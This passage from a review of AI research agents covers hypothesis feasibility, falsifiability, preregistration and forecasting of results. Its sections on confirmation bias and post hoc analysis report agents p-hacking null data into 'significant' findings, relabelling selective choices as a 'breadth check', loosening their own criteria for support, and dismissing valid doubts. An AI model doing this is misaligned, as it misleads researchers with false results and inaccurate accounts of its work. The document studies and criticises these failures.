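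Both implementers worked from the same text, so the fall in completion shows that completion depends on the implementer. GPT-5 may have been worse at coding, or Sonnet may have found it easier to fill gaps in its own descriptions. Having Sonnet implement GPT-5's ideas would help separate these explanations. The implementer could revise a code change that would not apply to the original program, but a bug during the experiment ended the attempt. The study reports that many promising ideas failed because of the implementer's limits.

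Completion is also a weaker standard than the one Bansal and colleagues used, because an implementer can complete a run without faithfully carrying out the idea. A failed run is usually evidence about the code or equipment, so it should not count against the hypothesis.

Strictly screening ideas for how easily an agent can carry them out risks narrowing the range of ideas it proposes. In another part of the same study, the researchers saw similar narrowing on one task when they trained a model to propose higher-scoring ideas, with failed runs scored as zero. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end.

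### From hypothesis to robot in a yeast laboratory

Physical experiments add limits that a code-writing agent does not face, such as which chemicals are in stock and what the robots can handle. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that uses the laboratory robot Eve to run experiments on baker's yeast.

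The system started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. The researchers included only traits that their laboratory could work with, so they did part of the feasibility check before generating any hypotheses. Software then searched the database for patterns among yeast mutants and linked those patterns to the mutants' amino acid levels, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. For example, mutants that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain less arginine, so adding arginine might protect yeast from lithium.

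Turning a hypothesis like this into a protocol took five steps:

1. GPT-4o received the hypothesis, background information, standard protocols and the laboratory's constraints. It wrote an explanation and a basic plan. The system also chose a control, which was an amino acid with no link to the trait in its statistical model.
2. GPT-4o wrote several versions, and a second agent picked one for its relevance, safety and consistency with the information supplied.
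3. A person checked the plan for safety.
4. A third agent converted the plan into a structured file. The system checked the file against the original hypothesis and regenerated it up to three times if it failed.
5. Other software turned the file into a layout for the sample plate and instructions for the robots.

The yeast grew for 20 hours with different combinations of the stress and the added nutrient. The robots measured growth, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells. Leaving out the term for the control, the analysis had the form

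$$\log(\text{growth}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 TC$$

where $T$ is 1 when the stress is present and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the concentration of the nutrient. The hypothesis is about $\beta_3$, which shows whether the nutrient has a different effect on stressed cells.

Each hypothesis claimed that adding a nutrient would raise its level inside the cells, and that the higher level would change the cells' resistance to a stress. The mass spectrometer made it possible to test the first claim separately.

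| Nutrient added | Stress | Level inside the cells | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Rose | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | No clear rise | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | No clear rise | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | No clear rise | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | High sugar | Rose | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Rose | Higher | No clear change |
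| Proline | Lactic acid | Rose | Higher | No clear change |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Fell | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |

(Where the paper's text and its summary table disagree, these entries follow the text.)

Resistance changed as predicted in three of the nine cases and in the opposite direction in three others. The predictions therefore did no better than guessing the direction of each clear effect, but nine cases are too few to judge the method. The aminoadipate hypothesis was a follow-up based on data from an earlier experiment.

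Only the first case, caffeine with arginine, supports both claims. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone by 2.5% for each millimole per litre. Together, they reduced growth by a further 19.0% per millimole, and the level of arginine inside the cells rose as intended. Glutamate made cells more sensitive to spermine, but its level inside the cells did not clearly rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a substance the cells make from glutamate may be responsible. Aminoadipate partly protected cells from formic acid, but its level inside them fell, according to the summary table. The glutamate and aminoadipate effects may be real discoveries, but the experiments do not support the proposed explanations for them.

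The last case in the table required no new experiment. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the system could use those results to lower the hypothesis's priority. Searching for existing data is an easy feasibility check that can sometimes make a run unnecessary.

People still prepared stock solutions, moved some plates, transferred files between machines and reviewed safety. The language models had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. In a university news article, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the study's senior author, Ross King, says that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and "ensuring ethical oversight".

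### How well do models judge feasibility?

Studies use "feasibility" to mean different things. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as feasible if a skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current knowledge and technology. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) describes feasibility assessment as selecting the hypotheses most likely to give positive results. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) judges feasibility by whether a claim fits established knowledge and whether concrete experiments could support or refute it.

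An agent has to answer the narrower question of whether it can carry out a particular plan with its own tools and budget. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to make a new alloy that an agent without a furnace could not. Good results on these benchmarks would therefore not guarantee good decisions about particular plans.

*SFBench* contains 197 feasible and infeasible claims about materials, which experts wrote and scored from −2 to 2. Costello and colleagues found judging feasibility challenging for recent GPT models. They recommend dating each judgment, because new technology can make an infeasible claim feasible.

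Bao and colleagues compared three models with the scientists who rated AI hypotheses about their own research. No model's ratings of feasibility, novelty or probability of being true correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The models rated almost everything as acceptable, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly changed this, so a screen that relied on them would reject very little.

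Those models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are now old. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three experts rated 72 ideas on six qualities. The model's average correlation with the experts was 0.59, slightly above the 0.57 between experts. But feasibility was not one of the six qualities. The closest was soundness, which was the hardest for both people and models to agree on. It was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

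Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. Scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues rated hypotheses as more feasible when they resembled their own work. This may be because they know how to test such ideas, but they may also underestimate unfamiliar methods. For computational proposals, an agent can get more direct evidence of feasibility by writing the code and running it briefly on a small sample.

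### When the experiment runs but tests something else

A successful run shows that a procedure works, but not that it measures what the proposal is about. In one task used by Bansal and colleagues, a model predicts which requests for free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the dataset names a giver, and the score rose by 2.75σ, one of the largest gains among the published examples. According to SNAP's *Web data*, the official description of the dataset, the giver field identifies the person who satisfied the request. A filled-in field therefore shows that the request succeeded, so the gain revealed nothing about what makes a request persuasive.

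In other cases, the intended change never takes effect. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether black carbon, or soot, can trap winter pollution in China's Guanzhong Basin by warming the air above it. Two of the four runs were supposed to contain extra black carbon, but they produced almost the same results as the normal runs. The experiment therefore could not test the hypothesis, even though all 76 of the agent's recorded actions had succeeded. The system correctly reported that the extra black carbon had not taken effect, and did not conclude that the mechanism was false.

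That experiment may also have averaged pollution over too large an area. The daily measurements were averages over the whole simulated area, a square about 2,700 km across, while the basin is only a few hundred kilometres long. Even a substantial rise in pollution within the basin could barely change such an average.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that in biology, too, the laboratory test and the options given to a robot limit what its results can show. An automated system may find a design that scores better on a laboratory test, but a better score does not show that a treatment would help patients or explain why the design works.

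An agent can often check that a change has taken effect before running the full experiment. In the black-carbon case, the agent could have used a short simulation to compare soot levels under the two settings, then corrected the input before running all four simulations.

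## What must be fixed in advance so that a result can count against a proposal?

For a result to count against a proposal, the agent has to say how it will interpret the result before it sees the data. Otherwise, an experiment can run correctly and measure the right thing, yet have no bearing on the proposal. Suppose recall falls when an agent adds local features to its model for aerial photographs. If the agent hasn't committed to an interpretation, it could drop the idea, or blame the training settings and keep the idea unchanged.

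The requirement that a proposal be refutable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a scientific claim must rule something out. He also held that a claim deserves credit for surviving tests it could easily have failed, not for the number of examples that agree with it.

The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure in his 1964 article *Strong Inference*. A researcher lists several rival explanations, designs an experiment in which every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the explanations that remain. The rivals matter because a result can only favour one explanation over another. For example, a rival to the claim about local features is that any extra trainable parameters would raise recall just as much.

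### How much can a result teach?

Bayes' rule puts both ideas into numbers. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A$ an alternative and $R$ the result, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(A \mid R)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(H)}{P(A)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid A)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses: $H$, that text-guided local features help, and $A$, that a bigger model helps no matter what the extra parameters do. (The probabilities are invented.) The agent could compare the new model with the original baseline, or with a control of the same size as the new model that selects local features at random.

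| Result | Chance if $H$ is true | Chance if $A$ is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $H$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model beats the baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| New model beats the same-size control | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |
| New model does not beat the same-size control | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 25% |

Beating the baseline doesn't help the agent tell which explanation is right, because that result was equally likely under both. A hundred flawless repeats would make the agent more certain that recall rises, but the odds between $H$ and $A$ would stay even.

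The comparison with the same-size control can raise or lower the agent's confidence in its hypothesis. A result can raise confidence only if another possible result would have lowered it, so an experiment that would make the agent more confident whatever happened is not a test. Here the agent expects to win the comparison 40% of the time. A win would raise its confidence to 88% and a loss would lower it to 25%, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the 50% it started with. Popper's refutation is the extreme case, in which the hypothesis gives the observed result a probability of zero, but noisy experiments rarely allow that.

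Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but even rough values are useful if the agent writes them down before the run, because it then has to work out what the rival explanation predicts. If the ratio is near 1, the agent has a reason to redesign the experiment before running it.

### A hypothesis in four parts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryRSI*, include these requirements in their definition of a hypothesis, which they write as

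$$\mathcal{H} = (c, \pi, d, a)$$

A hypothesis is *testable* if a feasible investigation could produce evidence that supports, weakens or limits the claim. It is *valuable* if settling the question would add to understanding or change a research decision. One example uses MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a falling level usually suggests recovery. In some intensive-care patients, creatinine falls while they still produce little urine.

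| Part | What it must state | Intensive-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, $c$ | The population, the quantity to observe and what is uncertain | In adults who survive a first stay of at least 48 hours, repeated mismatch between creatinine and urine may signal a higher risk of returning to intensive care or dying in hospital within 48 hours of leaving the unit |
| Investigation plan, $\pi$ | Data, comparisons, controls and analysis | Look for mismatch in the last two days of the stay, then compare models that predict the outcome for patients whose records played no part in training |
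| Decision criteria, $d$ | Which outcomes support the claim, weaken it or settle nothing | *Support:* stable information about risk beyond the baseline. *Weaken:* the signal fades after adjustment. *Unclear:* too few events or unstable estimates |
| Alternative explanations, $a$ | Rival accounts and measurement problems | Sicker patients may have both mismatch and worse outcomes; treatment may change both measurements; doctors may discharge patients with different risks; frequent testing may make mismatch easier to detect |

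The plan compares four models. The first uses ordinary clinical data, the second adds the current mismatch, and the third adds repeated mismatch. The fourth adds summaries from a more complex model of how a patient's condition changes over time. The comparison between the second and third models matters most because the claim is about repetition. If the third does no better than the second, a single reading is enough.

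The decision criteria are the weakest part of the plan. The published outline gives no threshold for "stable" or "fades", so two readers could reach opposite verdicts from the same small improvement. A stricter version would require the third model to beat the second by a stated margin and would state how many deaths and readmissions are needed to draw a conclusion. Adding the number of blood tests to the first model would help address the last alternative explanation. Zhong and colleagues present the study as a plan and report no clinical result.

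### Who judged DiscoveryRSI's improvement?

DiscoveryRSI is also the name of the system that wrote this plan. Its agents propose, criticise and revise hypotheses, and the system records who contributed what. The developers used the records behind well-rated hypotheses to train a 27-billion-parameter model, then repeated the process with the improved system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the hypotheses on 241 research questions:

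| Quality | Base model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.86 | 5.39 |
| Falsifiability | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Alternative explanations | 4.44 | 5.98 |
| Whether available data could answer the question | 3.73 | 4.99 |
| Feasibility | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The model learned to specify tests better, but the judge rated its questions as slightly less important and less original. An agent could produce the same pattern by moving towards narrow questions, which are easier to test.

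No people took part in that comparison. In a separate evaluation, 27 doctors, medical students and doctoral students in bioscience reviewed 292 proposals without knowing which model had written them. On a four-point scale, they rated DiscoveryRSI's model above GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, for importance (3.10 against 2.94) and for keeping claims within the evidence (3.37 against 3.16). GPT-6 Luna scored higher for fit with the data, alternative explanations and informative results, which are similar to the qualities that improved most according to GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers never compared the trained model with its own earlier version, so their ratings neither contradict nor confirm the rise from 4.86 to 5.39.

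DiscoveryRSI's revisions raised the average score from reviewers by 0.07 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's raised it by 0.03 and GPT-6 Luna's lowered it by 0.01. These are tiny changes on a four-point scale. Zhong and colleagues leave running the investigations to future work, so nobody knows whether plans with higher falsifiability scores produce clearer verdicts.

### POPPER tests one implication after another

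A broad claim such as "this gene regulates that protein" has many possible consequences, and no single experiment covers them all. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that tests several consequences in turn while limiting false positives. POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that there is no relationship, rather than the researcher's hypothesis.

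In each round, a design agent chooses a prediction that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the available datasets, so it cannot use the data values to pick a test that will give a favorable result. Another model checks whether the test is relevant. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis, which yields a *p*-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect.

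Repeating ordinary tests until one succeeds would produce many false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each *p*-value into an *e-value*, a score that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

POPPER multiplies the e-values from its tests, which works like a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is at most one in ten. POPPER can therefore limit false positives to a chosen rate $\alpha$ by rejecting the null only when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. This limit holds even if the agent stops early or adds another test after a disappointing one.

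Huang and colleagues give the example of whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use to signal to each other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the product has to reach 10.

| Test | *p*-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity track that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
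| Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | None | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

(The paper gives the *p*-values and three of the products. The remaining figures follow from the formula with $\kappa = 0.5$. The final product matches only if the third test, which yielded no *p*-value, counted as 0.5.)

On three benchmarks, POPPER wrongly rejected true null hypotheses between 8.2% and 10.3% of the time, close to the 10% target, and it detected about 60% of real relationships. Without the relevance check, the error rate rose to 34% on the interleukin-2 benchmark. On that benchmark, nine computational biologists had error and detection rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long, although a comparison with so few people might not reveal a real difference.

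The guarantee assumes that each test's "no effect" statement follows from the null hypothesis, which is hard to ensure in biology. In the second test in the table, for example, ZAP70 is active in T cells, which also produce interleukin-2, so tissues with many T cells will tend to show both even if the gene does not regulate the protein. The test could easily give a small *p*-value even when the null hypothesis is true. Huang and colleagues created their null examples by shuffling columns of data, which removes this kind of indirect association along with any direct effect, so error rates may be higher on real data than the ones they measured.

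POPPER never rejects the original hypothesis. If the product stays low, the relationship may not exist, or the tests may have been too weak to detect it. To count a null result against the hypothesis, the agent would also need to state how large an effect it expected and how likely each test was to find it.

### Beliefs before and after a test

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires an agent proposing a hypothesis to write down an observable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true, with reasons. After a test, the agent attaches the evidence and states a new probability. It can mark the hypothesis supported only if that probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It can shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further. The software records each change in a log that nobody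 can rewrite without being detected.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces prefers. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and the evidence lowered it to 0.14. The agent then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The probability of another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83. The agent could therefore revise its probabilities in both directions, at least when it started out uncertain.

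Every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say this could mean that the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it did not test them severely enough.

The first reading has some support. The agent formed many of its later hypotheses by refining or merging earlier ones that already had evidence behind them. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones. The agent also put the final rule for each question to a test it could have failed, by using it to predict structures for compounds the agent had not examined when it formed the rule.

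If an agent's probabilities are accurate, about one in five of the hypotheses it rates at 0.8 should be false, and ten independent hypotheses with that rating would all be true only about 11% of the time. The 11% figure is only a rough guide because hypotheses that share parents are not independent, but a perfect record suggests that the starting probabilities were too low or that the tests let some false hypotheses through.

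The thresholds also make the outcome less impressive. A hypothesis that starts at 0.81 already meets the requirement for support. To refute a hypothesis that starts at 0.8, the odds must fall from 4:1 to 1:4, which takes evidence 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. For one that starts at 0.35, a ratio of just over 2 is enough. Bayes' rule justifies this difference if the starting probabilities are sound, but here the same agent chose the probabilities, designed the tests and certified the evidence.

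The logs are not enough to determine which reading is right. A direct test would be to give the agent plausible but false hypotheses, have it assign each one a high initial probability, and count how many it refutes. Recording the expected result under a rival explanation before each run would also show whether the tests were severe.

### Do agents take contrary results seriously?

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret evidence in its favour. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues measured it with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers", but many participants guessed something narrower and kept proposing triples that fitted their guess.

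The same was true of language models in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), where models that proposed more triples contradicting their own guess found the rule more often. Prompting models to consider opposites or to look for two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The gain came from models that reason at length before answering. Among models that answer directly, the two-rule prompt lowered average success from about 19% to 13%.

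Testing a case that fits the guess can still refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "each number is two more than the last", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets the answer "no". An agent should therefore choose a test on which rival explanations predict different answers, whether or not its own guess predicts "yes".

Contrary evidence also has to change the conclusion. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains and analysed a sample of their reasoning. In 68% of the sampled records, the agent gathered some evidence and then continued without using it. Agents revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. The 26% is hard to interpret because the sample includes runs in which the agent may never have met a contrary result.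 The records were labelled by a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its labels closely matched people's on a sample of 25. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have surpassed.

Telling an agent to look for opposing evidence can raise or lower its accuracy. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave search agents a starting hypothesis, sometimes a wrong one, and told them to seek evidence against their leading answer. A Qwen model opened opposing sources 22.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. A MiniMax model opened them 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

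An agent can also defend a negative conclusion against valid doubts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data it had made itself. An earlier, easier version of the data had given 100% accuracy. The agent acknowledged in its report that the data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with irrelevant arguments. Decision criteria therefore need to cover how the agent will create or choose its data, because otherwise it can manufacture a refutation as easily as a success.

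### When agents choose the analysis after seeing the data

*HARKing*, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes a counterpart for language models, in which a researcher rewrites prompts until the output fits an existing hypothesis. *P-hacking* is the related practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

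In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested coding agents on simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measurements, none of which the programme affected. They asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6 Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 trials, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

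The agents' false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, not from faulty statistical code. Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs GPT-6 Luna had written and ran them on new data with no effects. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the expected 5%.

A significant result from GPT-6 Luna is almost no evidence that the programme had an effect. In further simulations, where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the agent reported a significant result every time. The probability that it reports one when there is no effect is 98%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02. A test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 78.8% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, its likelihood ratio is about 16.

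Gunsilius and colleagues also developed a correction for analyses an agent has already chosen. They rerun the agent on many smaller samples of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks good. In a study of minimum wages, GPT-6 Luna was 1.72 times as likely to pick its analysis when the *p*-value was at least as low as the original. The correction multiplied the original *p*-value by 1.72, raising it from 0.025 to 0.043.

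This brought the false positive rate close to 5% in the simulations, but it required hundreds of reruns and detected the 6.2-point effect only 49.5% of the time. Choosing the analysis in advance needs less computation and detects real effects more often, provided the researcher chooses well. The fixed test in the simulation had an advantage because it targeted an outcome that the programme did change.

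An agent's description of its own conduct is a poor substitute for a record made in advance. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna tried six outcomes and wrote that this was a "breadth check", not a result-driven decision. It then reported the outcome with the clearest effect. In reruns, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as strong.

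The rule for deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis must be fixed in advance, along with the analysis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested the effect of prompting coding agents to favour results that supported a hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its conclusions did, because it relaxed its rule for what counted as support. In one run, it cited a result with a *p*-value of 0.10 as "the largest negative point estimate". A threshold written in advance would have made the change in the rule obvious.

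### What preregistration changed in human science

Human researchers deal with the same problem by *preregistration*, which means publishing their hypotheses, outcome measures, exclusion rules and analysis plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) illustrates the need for it with Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which repeatedly reanalysed data until significant results appeared. Journals retracted 18 of the laboratory's papers.

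Published studies report positive results less often when researchers commit to their plans in advance. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar contrast among large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did.

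Neither comparison isolates the effect of preregistration. Registered Reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. The later heart trials may have tested treatments against better standard care. But the differences are so large that selective analysis and publication probably explain much of them.

Agents make preregistration harder to enforce. It works best when the data do not yet exist. If the dataset already exists, an agent can analyse it many times in an afternoon and then register the version that worked. When a language model produces the measurements, for example by labelling texts, Thomas and colleagues suggest registering the study and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. In their preregistered test of prompts and settings that had produced false effects, six of the seven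 effects disappeared on the new model.

For an agent working with existing data, a simpler safeguard is to withhold part of the data until the agent has filed its plan. POPPER's rule that the design agent sees only descriptions of the data has the same purpose. In both cases, software has to enforce the restriction, because an agent that can open the data file may read it.

### What if something other than the hypothesis failed?

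An experiment tests a hypothesis together with *auxiliary assumptions*, for example that the instrument works, the code is correct and the intended change took effect. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. An agent could therefore always save its hypothesis by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

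Results can still count against a hypothesis, even though the objection rules out certain refutation. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%. If the equipment works, the probability of a positive result is 80% when the hypothesis is true and 10% when it is false. If the equipment is broken, the probability is 10% either way. A negative result then lowers the hypothesis to about 21% if the agent is 95% sure that the equipment works, but only to about 38% if it is 50% sure. Checking the equipment first therefore makes a negative result much more informative.

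The agent should therefore list the main auxiliary assumptions in the plan, with a check for each. In the soot simulation described earlier, the extra soot never took effect. The plan could have included a rule that the test counts only if soot levels rise by a stated amount.

In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the agent fixes the criteria for support and falsification before each experiment. If the required condition did not occur, or the outcome was missing or ambiguous, it calls the test inconclusive and counts it neither for nor against the hypothesis. This rule prevents excuses only if the agent applies the same checks to results that support the hypothesis. If it looks for bugs only after a failure, it will accept successes caused by bugs.

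### Does exploratory research need a hypothesis?

Much useful research starts without a prediction. A biologist may measure thousands of genes to see which change, and an agent may browse a dataset for unusual patterns. Requiring a refutable hypothesis at that point would force the agent to invent one, and rejecting every proposal without one would block a common source of new ideas.

An agent can explore without a hypothesis as long as it does not treat what it finds as already tested. If it searches a large dataset for a striking pattern, it will probably find one whether or not the pattern is real, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for GPT-6 Luna's findings. The pattern is then a hypothesis, and the agent needs new or reserved data to test it.

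In EvoBelief, an unexpected event can suggest a rule, but the agent can't use that rule to guide later predictions or plans until it has independent support from later episodes and different objects. For instance, if one batch of a compound breaks down when heated to 90 °C, the agent has to see the same thing in another batch before it relies on the rule. Later counterexamples can narrow or remove the rule.

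An exploratory proposal can still fix some things in advance: which data the agent will examine, how much it will spend, which data it will hold out, and what criterion a pattern must meet in the held-out data to be kept.

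## How well can models tell which proposals will work before they are run?

An agent may have dozens of proposals with clear tests and decision criteria, but enough computing time to run only three. To choose, it can ask a model how appealing each proposal looks, which of two will score higher, or how much each will change the score.

A model may be asked to rate a proposal's appeal, pick the better of two ideas, or forecast how much an idea will change the score, and it may do one of these well and another badly. A rating of appeal can mix the chance of success with novelty, importance and clear writing. A choice between two ideas can be checked by running both, but it doesn't show whether the better one is worth running, since both might lower the score. A forecast of the size of the change does show whether an idea is worth running, but it is harder to get right.

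A proposal's appeal is the weakest guide to whether it will work. In the Stanford execution trial, experts' ratings of proposals barely tracked the results. Models' ratings can be worse than guessing. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o-mini rated how disruptive papers would be from their titles and abstracts. If one of the most cited 2% of papers were paired with another paper, the model would rate the highly cited one higher only about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and citations are a poor measure of whether a method works.

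### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,585 pairs of ideas from published AI papers. Each pair came from one paper that had compared both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. Models read descriptions of the two ideas without the results and predicted the winner. They saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the winner both times to be marked correct.

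GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a literature search. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. The untrained model may therefore have had some skill that its sensitivity to order hid.

Five human researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The system's lead of seven pairs is modest, but the researchers' score fits the trial's finding that reviewers rarely foresee disappointing results.

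Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford project. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline. Leaving out ties, it was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the ideas lost to their baselines, always predicting a loss would also have scored well, but Wen and colleagues do not report that score.

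*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% under the same both-orders rule, against 61.1% for GPT-5. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained model's score fell to 45.7% and GPT-5's to 46.0%. Another version of the small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs without further training. Some of what these models learn carries over to new data, but a score in one field does not reliably predict accuracy in another.

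### How large will the effect be?

Bansal and colleagues, who ran the implementer swap, designed their main experiment to test forecasts of how large a change's effect would be. They took eight past Kaggle competitions, including ones on taxi fares, dog breeds and toxic comments, and started each from a working program with a middling score. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to every program, then two further changes to each of the four results. That made 12 ideas per model per task, or 288 in all, of which 269 produced usable data.

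The models had to propose an improvement in half of the cases and a plausible change that would lower the score in the other half. Both kinds of attempt sometimes failed. Kimi K3's attempted improvements raised the score only 52% of the time, and 27% of its attempts to lower the score raised it instead.

Five models then forecast the new score for each idea, given the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented it. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues again expressed every score change in units of σ.

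| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

*R²* is the share of variation that forecasts and outcomes have in common, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The slope is the average rise in the forecast when the actual change is 1σ larger. Even the weakest model predicted direction better than a rule of always predicting a fall, which would have been right a little over half the time.

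All the slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When the score rose by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2σ on average. In one case, a change to the training labels lowered the score on a leaf-classification task by 1.16σ, but Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of only 0.31σ.

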